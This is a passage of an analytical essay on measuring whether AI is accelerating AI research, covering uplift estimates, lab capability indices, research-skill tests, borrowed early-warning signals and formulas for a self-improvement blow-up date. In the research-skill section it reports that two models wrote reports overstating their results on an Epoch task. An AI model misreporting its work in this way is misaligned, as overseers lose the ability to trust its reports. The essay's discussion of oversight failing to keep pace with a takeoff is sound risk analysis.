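The estimate is almost the same whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on other work. AI must then make each hour of coding 23 times as productive for output to rise eightfold, and the uplift is 2.75. If they are substitutes, with an elasticity of 3, researchers spend 95 per cent of their time coding. Each hour then needs to be only 4.2 times as productive, and the uplift is 3.07.

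But the result depends heavily on β, which Kwa set to one-half because most people he asked found that reasonable. Eightfold output would imply an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70 per cent.

Kwa names three other ways the figure could be too high:

- **Longer code.** AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, changes made with AI had about 1.83 times as many lines, though the interval ran from 1.22 to 2.57. Adjusting for this, and for AI helping more with less important code, gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.
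- **Code of little use.** Researchers now write tools and run checks that nobody would have bothered with before.
- **Time spent badly.** The model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits their research. Some may code more because it has become more fun.

After weighing these, Kwa arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5. Some colleagues at METR think a single metric can't support so firm a conclusion. The figure could also be higher, since AI probably helps with work other than coding. A 1.3-fold speed-up in that work would raise the 2.83 figure to 3.22.

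Kwa's estimate and Cotra's tenfold uplift imply pace multipliers that are much closer together than the uplifts themselves. Under Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. If software supplies between half and two-thirds of overall progress, the pace multiplier is then about 1.4 to 1.5, before allowing for harder problems. This is well inside METR's range and close to its estimate for all developers. The required uplift rises steeply with the pace multiplier, so a modest error in the pace produces a very large error in the uplift. Kwa's figure also covers an earlier period and only one kind of work.

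### Compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI triples effective labour and the company triples compute for experiments, software progress triples. On a logarithmic scale, 55 per cent of that gain comes from AI and 45 per cent from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to compute. The remaining 20 per cent has other causes.

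The calculation assumes that the price of extra compute stays constant, but Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If extra compute cost more, Anthropic would add less of it, and AI's share of the combined gain would be larger. Tadepalli estimates that this share would reach 80 per cent only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold each time compute doubled. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic actually did, because they have no data on its experiments, so the calculation can only model what a sensible company would have done.

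One could also dispute that the extra compute is a rival explanation. If Anthropic bought it only because AI had made researchers more productive, then neither increase would have happened without AI, and AI caused the whole gain. But Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what comes next. A loop that needs three times as many chips to triple its speed will slow down when growth in the chip supply slows, while a loop driven by AI labour alone could continue on the same hardware.

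The required labour uplift would also be much smaller if the company increased its compute for experiments in proportion. Making software progress two and a half times as fast would then take a 2.5-fold uplift, compared with 5.3-fold if that compute stayed on its old trend.

### A new training method

In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread. Epoch's index for the leading models began to grow about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. That acceleration occurred at OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but had a similar break about a year later. In both cases, a roughly steady growth rate doubled at the break and then stayed roughly steady. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI doing research, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough to do it.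 Anthropic's break could therefore be a later instance of the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning.

This is a serious alternative because it explains why each company sped up once and why the industry as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but claims that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. In a model with diminishing returns, a single discovery should lose its effect as researchers use up the gains it made possible, so something must be sustaining the faster pace. But reinforcement learning may not have run out of easy gains yet, and the evidence that persuaded METR otherwise is not public.

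Anthropic's index figures from the spring also look more like a jump than a steady bend. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, equivalent to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released after it, was back within the margin of error of the old trend. Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model, so its score is weak evidence about the company's best work. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models METR added rule out a single jump followed by a return to normal. They make that less likely, but the change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

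### Results from Google

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

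AI wrote most of Google's production code at the time, although about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's case is a reason to be cautious about inferring research progress from code, because a company can automate much of its programming without a measurable change in how fast its models improve.

A month later, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains, as reported in DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly doing well again?", 2026). The remark and the October report don't necessarily conflict. AI can contribute a lot to each new model while the growth rate stays constant, if its help only offsets the increasing difficulty of the research. Things may also have changed since the period the report covered. But an executive's interview comments about the company's success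 are weaker evidence than an index measured over time, so the October finding should count for more until Google publishes newer data.

Google's result does not refute METR's either, because the companies use different indices and may use AI differently. Together, the two results suggest that any large acceleration was not yet common to all the leading companies in autumn 2026.

### Tests of research skill

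Tests on fixed tasks avoid having to separate AI's effect from everything else a company does. They show which parts of research AI can do well, and recent results are mixed.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of compute for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though the method was not new to them.

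*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately from their execution. On eight open-ended research tasks, a model or person chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

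Using compute 2.3 times as efficiently is like having 2.3 times as much. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up software progress by about 45 per cent if the gain held for all of a company's experiments. The TasteVal result therefore matters most for the argument that a shortage of compute will stop the loop. But eight tasks are a narrow basis for a conclusion, and they may be easier to experiment on with little compute than the largest training runs are.

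The two tests probably disagree because they measure different skills. TasteVal gives the model a goal and has it look for an efficient way to reach it. Epoch's task also had a clear goal, but success required the kind of new idea that a good research team occasionally has. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in *When AI builds itself*, writing that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. An AI like this could speed up human researchers considerably without being able to replace them.

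### One-off speed-up or compounding loop

In a compounding loop, better AI raises the growth rate, and the faster growth produces still better AI, which raises the growth rate again. A higher growth rate alone does not show that the loop is compounding, because a one-off speed-up also raises the growth rate, though only once.

The table shows three ways progress could continue after its pace has doubled. In the first, AI gives a single boost to labour and then stops getting more useful to researchers. The calculation uses Jones's equation with λ = 0.5 and the growth in staff and efficiency from Tadepalli's estimate of r. In the second, AI's help grows just fast enough to offset the problems getting harder. In the third, every gain in capability that would once have taken a year raises the pace by another 10 per cent.

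| Years after the pace doubles | Single boost | Help that keeps up | Compounding loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

A single boost fades because the faster pace uses up easy discoveries sooner, so even a constant pace of 2.0 requires AI to keep getting more helpful. After one year, the three paths are at 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish them, and METR measured an average over the year, which makes distinguishing them even harder.

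The first path is less likely if newer models raise labour uplift again, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If this applied to all research labour, software progress would be about 38 per cent faster with the same compute.

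By comparing two models, the design also avoids the need for a group without AI, which had made earlier trials unreliable. When METR (2026) tried to compare programmers with and without AI, many refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. People who expect the most help from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate uplift. However, the new trial was only a pilot with one task, shortening a script's running time, and AI does best on well-specified problems like this.

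Anthropic's code output supports the same conclusion. Compared with 2021–2024, output per person was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as high in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as high in the second. If half of working time is spent on coding, Kwa's formula gives a labour uplift of about 1.6, then 2.4, then 2.8. The same caveats about code apply, and the second increase was smaller than the first. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a one-time boost from AI.

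Telling the second path from the third is harder because rising uplift is compatible with both. It requires evidence that the growth rate itself has risen more than once. The published index data show one clear increase at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and none at Google. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system cards gave its acceleration as "at least" 1.5 times and later as about 1.7, but the two figures lie within METR's interval and come from different sets of models, so they can't show that the pace is still rising.

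A company could provide better evidence by publishing how much its index, staff, training compute and experiment compute grew in each successive six-month period. METR could repeat its fixed-task trial with each new model and add tasks that require original ideas. If uplift kept rising while the growth rate stayed level, AI would only be keeping up with harder problems. If the growth rate rose again without a matching increase in compute or staff, compounding would be the more likely explanation.

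## Looking for early-warning signals

An early-warning signal would show that a much larger change is coming, whereas measurements of a faster pace describe an acceleration that has already begun. Researchers have looked for such signals in ecosystems, the climate, financial markets and electronic circuits. Each signal depends on a particular mechanism, so it is useful for AI only if a self-improvement loop works in a similar way.

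### Slow recovery near a tipping point

The best-known signal is critical slowing down. A stable system recovers from small disturbances, but it recovers more slowly when it is close to a tipping point. A fish population that used to recover from a bad year in two seasons might need ten when close to collapse.

Researchers rarely see a clean recovery, because new disturbances arrive before the effects of the last one have faded. They use two statistics instead. Autocorrelation, α (alpha), measures how strongly each deviation from the stable state carries over to the next measurement. Variance measures how large the deviations are. In the simplest model, each deviation is α times the previous one plus a random shock. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance V of the deviations settles where V = α²V + σ², which gives

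variance = σ² / (1 − α²)

Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance from 1.33 times σ² to 5.26 times σ², about fourfold, although the shocks are no larger. A deviation shrinks to less than a tenth of its size within four measurements when α is 0.5, but takes 22 measurements to do so when α is 0.9.

Researchers have tested these statistics on laboratory populations, a whole lake and records of past climates (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*). The signal does not always appear. When *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) applied both statistics to a cloud-cover system with a known tipping point, autocorrelation did not rise for any variable, and variance rose only for the fraction of sky covered by cloud.

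### Why a growing loop may not slow down

Critical slowing down presupposes a stable state that the system is about to lose. AI capability has no such state while it is growing. If a lucky discovery puts a company a month ahead on its growth curve, the company stays a month ahead because nothing pulls it back. The autocorrelation of capability is therefore close to 1 whether or not a runaway is coming. An analyst could subtract a fitted trend and study the deviations, but those depend on which curve the analyst chose.

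The growth rate is a better candidate for a stable state. In Jones's research equation with a growing human workforce, the growth rate does have a level to which it returns. If progress runs ahead, problems become harder sooner and the rate falls back. Suppose AI adds to the workforce, so that each doubling of AI efficiency multiplies total research labour by 2^s. The growth rate g then follows

dg/dt = g × [λn − (β − λs)g]

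where n is the growth rate of human staff. The steady growth rate is λn/(β − λs). With λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 and staff growing at 0.86 per year, it is about 1.1 per year without AI, twice that when s is 0.4, and four times that when s is 0.6. At s = 0.8 it becomes infinite, which is the tipping point.

However, the growth rate returns to its steady level at a speed of λn, which does not depend on s. A small deviation halves in 1.6 years, no matter how close the loop is to its tipping point. In this model, AI could approach a runaway without any critical slowing down, and the only warning would be the rising growth rate. Other models might behave differently, but normal autocorrelation would not be enough to show that a company is safe.

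### Accelerating ripples in bubbles

Sornette's group uses a different signal for financial bubbles, the log-periodic power law. Yan and colleagues write it as

log p(t) = A + B(t* − t)^m + C(t* − t)^m cos(ω log(t* − t) − φ)

where p is the price at time t. The other terms are:

- t* is the most likely end of the bubble.
- A is the logarithm of the price at t* (not the level of technology, as in Jones's equation).
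- B is negative and m is between 0 and 1, which makes the price rise faster and faster. The price is still finite at t*, but its growth rate becomes infinite.
- C sets the size of the oscillations around this rise.
- ω (omega) sets how quickly the oscillations speed up as t* approaches.
- φ (phi) shifts the peaks earlier or later.

The oscillations are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the remaining time. When ω is 6.4, a typical value before crashes, the time left shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from one peak to the next. If one peak comes 270 days before t*, the next ones come about 100, 37 and 14 days before it.

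Yan and colleagues attribute the acceleration to investors who copy one another. The oscillations come from a contest between investors who follow the trend and investors who sell when the price is far above what they think the asset is worth. Both groups react with a delay. A crash is most likely at t*, but it can come earlier or not at all. Preliminary work by the group suggested that about a third of bubbles end without a crash.

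AI research has no obvious counterpart to the investors who sell, so there is little reason to expect the same oscillations. A loop made of separate cycles could still produce a similar pattern. In the Solomonoff example, the doublings finish 24, 12, 6 and 3 months before the singularity, so they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left. But an analyst could see this directly in the lengths of the cycles. Fitting a curve with seven adjustable parameters to a few dozen AI models would add more uncertainty than information.

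### The forecasting record

Yan and colleagues describe the method's two best-known successes, both forecasts. Using data up to 23 May 2008, the group gave an 80 per cent chance that the oil bubble would end between 17 May and 14 July. The price peaked on 3 July. On 10 July 2009 the group published a forecast giving the bubble in the Shanghai share index a 60 per cent chance of ending between 17 and 27 July and an 80 per cent chance of ending between 10 July and 10 August. The index peaked on 4 August, after the narrower window but within the wider one, and lost 22 per cent that month.

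Two successes are weak evidence unless we know how many forecasts failed. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2013) cites two earlier forecasts published in advance, only one of which was correct. The other was for a crash in Japanese government bonds in autumn 1995.

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues designed the experiment in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) to prevent selective reporting. They began with four assets. They wrote each forecast in a document and at first published only the document's digital fingerprint, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text. Six months later they released all the documents.

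| Asset | Window with a 60% chance of containing the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct – 29 Nov 2009 | Prices levelled off at about this time and later fell 11% in 30 days |
| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 – 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had already slowed one to two months before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 – 25 Feb 2010 | Price began a 13% fall within the window |
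| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 – 16 Mar 2010 | Price fell 12%, then rebounded strongly |

The group counted Brazilian shares and gold as successes. It judged that the bond bubble had ended too early for the forecast and that the cotton bubble was still growing. The report was honest, and because the documents were sealed, the group could not have changed a forecast afterwards. But it had not defined success in advance, and it put off comparing its results with chance. A fall of 11 to 13 per cent is also a weak test, since cotton had fallen by similar amounts during the previous year.

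In a later and much larger round in November 2010, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) forecast when 25 bubbles would end. They gave at least 15 forecasts the top mark and three the lowest, on a scale they call "somewhat subjective". However, at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data. Because most of the markets fell together, the 15 successes are closer to one correct forecast than to 15 independent ones.

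### Independent tests

Brée and Joseph looked for the pattern before crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. They counted 11 crashes, defined as falls of at least a quarter within 60 trading days of a peak. Only seven had fitted values of m and ω within the ranges that Sornette's group considers typical. They also found that the group had moved the start of the bubble later in four of its eight Hang Seng cases. Brée and Joseph thought two of these changes were clearly justified but could not see a reason for the other two.

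The theory derives the curve by assuming that investors want a rising price as compensation for the risk of a crash, so the expected price should never fall during a bubble. But Brée and Joseph report that the group's fitted curves fell at times in 18 of 30 cases. Other researchers ruled out such falls and tested the curve on American share prices from 1912 to 2000. It signalled a crash in only 65 of the 229 periods that were followed by one within a year.

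A curve can fit well and still give a poor crash date. Brée, Challet and Peirano showed that the quality of the fit depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and very little on others. The crash date is among the parameters that hardly affect it, so very different dates can fit almost equally well. Gustavsson and colleagues (2016), in *The timing of the popping*, found the forecasts accurate for most of the historical bubbles they studied, but the predicted dates depended heavily on when they made the forecast. They suggest treating the predicted date as the start of a period in which bad news could burst the bubble.

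The evidence for the oscillations is especially weak. In *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum tested for them in daily changes of the S&P 500 share index from 1980 to 1986, most of the build-up to the 1987 crash, and found that they were not statistically significant. But in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen point out that the oscillations during eight Hang Seng bubbles had nearly the same frequency. That would be an odd coincidence if the oscillations were noise, although the choice of where each bubble starts could affect this result.

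Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, found a more basic fault in a common test for the pattern. He built artificial price series from daily or monthly price changes drawn at random from the S&P 500's history, which destroys any real oscillation. The test should have found the pattern in 1 per cent of these series, but found it in 85 per cent of the monthly ones and 83 per cent of the daily ones. After Grobys corrected the test, the pattern was no longer significant in the real index.

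The most favourable statistical evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who used the curve to forecast rebounds after long falls in the S&P 500. They set the rules with data from before 1975 and tested them on later years. Their alarms caught more rebounds than randomly timed alarms of the same total length would have. This suggests that accelerating prices carry some information, but the study tested rebounds rather than crashes, and the alarms also relied on a separate pattern-recognition method.

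### Forecasting dragon-kings in a circuit

Researchers have forecast dragon-kings much more reliably in electronic circuits. Cavalcante, Oriá and colleagues (2013), in *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system*, built two nearly identical circuits whose voltages and currents varied chaotically. A one-way connection let the first circuit drive the second. The second usually copied the first almost perfectly, but occasionally the two briefly diverged. The size of each of these events was the largest gap between the two circuits.

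Small and medium events followed a power law, but very large ones formed an additional peak. Together, these dragon-kings were about as frequent as the power law would predict for all events above a certain size. The two circuits could drift only so far apart, so events that might have grown even larger piled up near the maximum.

The cause was a point where all the voltages and currents are zero. Near this point, tiny differences between the circuits grow quickly. The closer the first circuit came to zero, and the longer it stayed nearby, the larger the gap that followed. Cavalcante and colleagues therefore monitored only the first circuit's distance from zero, which could reach about 4. When this distance fell below 0.5 and stayed there, a very large event was likely.

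They then used the forecast to prevent the dragon-kings. Whenever the distance fell below 0.5, a second connection nudged the follower circuit back towards the leader. The nudges were only 3 per cent of the system's size and active 1.5 per cent of the time. The dragon-kings disappeared, while smaller events continued as before.

This was possible because the researchers knew the equations, had identified the unstable point in earlier work, and could measure the state of the first circuit continuously. The same kind of event also happened repeatedly, so they could choose the threshold that gave the fewest false predictions. A nudge at the right moment was enough because the circuits were still close together when the warning came.

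Two later simulations used less direct methods. *Suppression of deterministic and stochastic extreme desynchronization events using anticipated synchronization* (2013) ran a second pair of circuits that anticipated the first pair, and reset the first pair before an event. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) forecast events with a type of neural network. A learned forecast requires less understanding of the mechanism, but many past events to learn from.

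Almost none of these advantages exist in AI research. Nobody has a reliable equation for it, outsiders cannot see its state, and there has been no takeoff from which to learn a threshold. However, the experiment does support monitoring causes. Cavalcante and colleagues watched the cause of the gap instead of waiting for the gap to grow, and an assessor could likewise watch what drives the self-improvement loop as well as the growth curve.

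### Transitions without warning

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three ways in which a system can tip:

- Bifurcation-induced tipping: conditions change slowly until the stable state disappears. Critical slowing down can give warning of this kind.
- Noise-induced tipping: random disturbances happen to push the system out of a state that is still stable.
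- Rate-induced tipping: the stable state never disappears, but it moves too fast for the system to follow.

Suppose a system closes the gap to its stable state at a rate of 2 per year and can't recover from a gap larger than 1. If the stable state moves by r units a year, the system trails it by r/2, so it can keep up at 1.9 units a year but not at 2.1. The recovery rate is the same at both speeds, so recovery doesn't slow down beforehand. Ashwin and colleagues found a similarly sharp limit in a simple climate model when they changed how much sunlight the planet reflects. The temperature settled when they set the speed of the change to 0.18 per year and ran away at 0.19, although a stable climate existed throughout.

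They conclude that there is no reason to expect methods based on critical slowing down to work for noise-induced or rate-induced tipping. This may be too pessimistic for rate-induced tipping. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, added random noise to a simple model and found that autocorrelation and variance did increase. But both the increase and the tipping came some time after the stable state had moved fastest, which leaves open whether the signal would be useful in practice.

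Both kinds of tipping could matter for AI. A chance discovery might push the loop past the point where it sustains itself, and studying earlier fluctuations would have given no warning. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings accept that researchers may never find a way to detect such purely random transitions in advance. Rate-induced tipping is a closer match for the rules and safety checks that have to keep up with AI. They might cope at one pace of progress and fail at a slightly faster one, without a series of worsening failures in between. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured how quickly oversight recovers when it falls behind.

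### False alarms

Warning signals can also appear when a system isn't approaching a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that normally returns to a stable size but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so the population's resilience never changed, but chance losses still wiped it out in 266 simulations. In these cases, autocorrelation and variance were more likely to rise before the collapse than in the simulations as a whole, because a run of losses looks like slow recovery.

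A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would wrongly conclude that the signals had detected worsening conditions. Boettiger and Hastings compare this to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. Testing a warning signal for AI only on technologies that had already taken off would introduce the same bias.

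In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. When they set the variance signal to catch 90 per cent of simulated systems that were approaching a tipping point, it also gave an alarm for 49 per cent of those that were not. If ten systems in a hundred were at risk, the signal would catch nine of them and give about 44 false alarms, so about five in six alarms would be false.

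A more specific test can reduce false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system approaching a tipping point to the simulated populations, and it gave no false alarms in the 266 collapses. But in their other study, a model-based test set to the same 90 per cent detection rate had a false alarm rate of 55 per cent, slightly worse than variance alone. Testing for a particular mechanism does not guarantee a reliable alarm, and it is a poor guide if the model of the mechanism is wrong.

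### Precursors of a self-improvement loop

A self-improvement loop should produce four warning signs of its own: AI does more of the research, it needs less human steering, each round of improvement takes less time, and the growth rate rises. Each of these changes could also have another cause.

| Precursor | Who could measure it | What else would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising growth rate | Companies, and evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI | More chips or staff, a new training method, or a flaw in the capability scale |
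| Shorter generation time | Companies; outsiders see only release dates | More chips for each training run, or smaller improvements released more often |
| Larger AI share of research work | Companies, from code records, activity logs and staff time | Longer code, or extra work of little value |
| Less human steering | Companies, or auditors with access to their logs | Looser rules, overconfident staff or easier tasks |

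**Growth rate** is the only precursor that outsiders can already measure, but it is a noisy signal because it requires comparing two uncertain growth rates. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow at a rate of about 2.3 per year. If each measured horizon has a typical error of 20 per cent, the change in growth rate from one six-month period to the next has an error of about 1 per year. The growth rate would have to rise by about 85 per cent to stand out clearly. With year-long periods, a rise of about 42 per cent would be enough, but measuring it would take twice as long. METR's actual errors are often larger than 20 per cent. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, which is close to the smallest change this method can detect. A further rise would have to be similarly large to be detected.

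**Generation time.** Companies know exactly when their training runs start and finish, so measurement error is small. It is harder to decide what counts as a generation. A company can release several versions of one underlying model within months, so the time between releases is a poor guide to how long the next pretraining run will take. Release dates also depend on marketing and safety testing. A company that releases models twice as often with half the improvement in each has not sped up, so the measurement has to include the gain per generation. Generation time can also stay constant while the loop gets stronger, because a company whose training becomes more efficient may choose to train a better model in the same time.

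**AI's share of the work.** The share depends on whether an analyst counts lines of code, hours or decisions. Lines of code are a poor measure, as Google's case showed. The share also becomes harder to interpret as it rises. Suppose AI does its part of every project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research is then twice as fast when AI does 50 per cent of the work and 20 times as fast when it does 95 per cent. An error of three percentage points barely changes the speed-up at 50 per cent, but at 95 per cent the true figure could be from 12.5 to 50 times. In practice, waiting for experiments would keep the speed-up lower. A company would learn more by recording how many hours of human work each project still needs.

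**Human steering.** A sharp fall in the share of code changes that need a person, which was about 88 per cent at Google, could mean that AI has become more capable, or only that people have stopped checking its work. But a rule that a person must approve every change would keep the share high even if the approvals had become a formality. To distinguish between these explanations, a company could let AI complete a random sample of low-risk projects alone and compare the results with those of projects that people had steered. If the results were equally good, the steering was no longer contributing much.

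The share of work and the amount of steering should change before the growth rate does, because they help drive it. In this they resemble the first circuit's distance from zero, which fell before the gap opened. But Cavalcante and colleagues had seen enough events to know that 0.5 was the right threshold, whereas nobody knows what share of automated research would be dangerous. An early change in these measures would therefore be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't be enough to predict a date.

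Agreement among the precursors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one new training method could raise the growth rate, let AI do more of the research and reduce the need for steering, all without a compounding loop. The Financial Bubble Experiment had the same problem when its assets fell together in November 2010. Repeated rises in the growth rate would be harder to explain by a one-time discovery, especially if AI's contribution rose first each time.

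Most of the necessary records are confidential, but companies could still use the sealed-forecast method from the Financial Bubble Experiment. They could write down which changes they expect and what they would count as an alarm, publish the document's digital fingerprint, and later let an auditor compare the document with the results. This would stop a company from redefining an alarm after it had gone off, though it would not make the signals less noisy.

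## Estimating the warning time before a blow-up

A rising growth rate is the only precursor that translates directly into a date. In a hyperbolic model, the time left until the singularity can be calculated from how quickly the growth rate has risen, without knowing the growth exponent p, which is poorly known. The answer can change by years if growth is not actually hyperbolic.

### The formula

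In the model dA/dt = kA^p with p above 1, the growth rate at time t is

growth rate = 1 / ((p − 1)(t* − t))

where t* is the blow-up date. The growth rate is therefore inversely proportional to the time left. Suppose it rises m-fold over an interval D, and call the time left at the end of that interval W. At the start, the time left was W + D, so

(W + D) / W = m

which gives

W = D / (m − 1)

The exponent p cancels out. Eth and Davidson's example of an automated researcher provides a quick check. The first doubling takes two months and the second a month and a half, so the growth rate rises by a third in two months. The formula gives 2 ÷ ⅓ = 6 months left after the first doubling, which matches the model's blow-up at eight months.

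A detector that goes off only when the growth rate has doubled leaves as much time before the blow-up as the doubling took. Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress also requires a doubled pace. If the pace took 16 months to double, at most 16 months would remain. A detector that went off at a 1.5-fold rise would leave twice as much time as the rise took, but noise would set it off more often.

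Comparing longer periods can give more warning. With the measurement errors assumed in the previous section's example, the growth rate must rise by about 85 per cent between two six-month periods to stand out clearly, but by only about 42 per cent between two year-long periods. On a hyperbola, the six-month comparison would therefore first show a clear rise less than five months before the blow-up, and the year-long comparison about 23 months before it. However, the year-long comparison requires two years of consistent records from before the alarm.

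### METR's figures as an illustration

METR compared the growth of Anthropic's capability index from March 2024 to October 2025 with its growth over the following year. The midpoints of the two periods are about 16 months apart, and the second falls near April 2026. With D = 16, the formula gives these results:

| Rise in growth rate (m) | Where the figure comes from | Time left from April 2026 | Blow-up date | Time left from December 2026 |
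|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 40 months | August 2029 | 32 months |
| 1.5 | Lower end of METR's interval | 32 months | December 2028 | 24 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 18 months | October 2027 | 10 months |
| 2.8 | Upper end of METR's interval | 9 months | January 2027 | 1 month |

The table illustrates the formula and is not a forecast. METR measured average growth over each period instead of growth at the midpoint, but using exact averages moves the dates by less than two months. The value of m matters far more, especially when it is small. Lowering m from 2.8 to 2.7 delays the blow-up by about two weeks, while lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4 delays it by eight months. The lowest value in METR's alternative analyses, 1.1, would put the blow-up in 2039.

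The dates also depend on three assumptions. The first is that the index's slope tracks the growth rate of capability. This would be true if every point on the index stood for the same percentage gain, but nobody has shown that it does. If recent points were easier to gain than earlier ones, the true m would be lower and the blow-up later.

The second assumption is that the growth rate rose smoothly. If it rose in a single step, as nostalgebraist suspects, the formula predicts a blow-up that will not happen. A mixture of smooth and sudden growth is also possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. If the interval stays at 16 months, a slope ratio of 1.63 would put the blow-up in May 2028, seven months later than a ratio of 1.9 does.

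The third is that the self-improvement loop caused the whole rise. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, as METR guesses, m is about 1.7 and the date moves to March 2028. If AI accounts for only 44 per cent, as Tadepalli calculates when allowing for extra experiment compute, m is about 1.4 and the date moves to August 2029.

Although p cancels out of the formula, it is still useful as a check. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions give a p of about 1.05 for a fully automated software loop. Software efficiency grew at about 0.92 per year in the data behind Tadepalli's estimate of returns to research. Even if it now grows two and a half times as fast, a p of 1.05 would put the blow-up nearly nine years away. The pace at Anthropic has risen much faster than such a loop would predict. This may be because AI is doing a growing share of the research, which adds acceleration that must end when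 the share reaches 100 per cent.

### The same figures under other growth laws

Two growth rates are enough to calculate a blow-up date but not to show that growth is hyperbolic. The next table extrapolates METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold rise in 16 months, in four ways. For each, it gives the date when progress would be ten times as fast as in the first period.

| How the growth rate continues | Ten times the old pace | Blow-up |
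|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| Rises by the same factor every 16 months | September 2029 | never |
| Rises by the same amount every 16 months | April 2038 | never |
| Single step, then constant | never | never |

All four growth laws match both measurements exactly. The second and third are super-exponential but have no singularity, like the borderline cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Switching between growth laws changes the date of the tenfold pace by more than a decade, whereas varying the estimate across METR's whole interval changes the hyperbola's blow-up date by about two years.

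Progress on the hyperbola also becomes dangerously fast before the blow-up date. The 14 months from April 2026 to June 2027 would bring almost five years of progress at the old pace. Safety measures would need to be in place by then, even if a minimum generation time prevented the singularity.

### Why automation gives little warning at first

A rising automated share can produce a hyperbola on its own. As in the previous section, suppose AI does its share f of the work instantly while people work at their old speed. Research speed is then

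1 / (1 − f)

The table assumes that the share rises by ten percentage points every six months.

| Automated share | Research speed | Time until full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 60 months |
| 20% | 1.25 | 48 months |
| 50% | 2 | 30 months |
| 80% | 5 | 12 months |
| 90% | 10 | 6 months |
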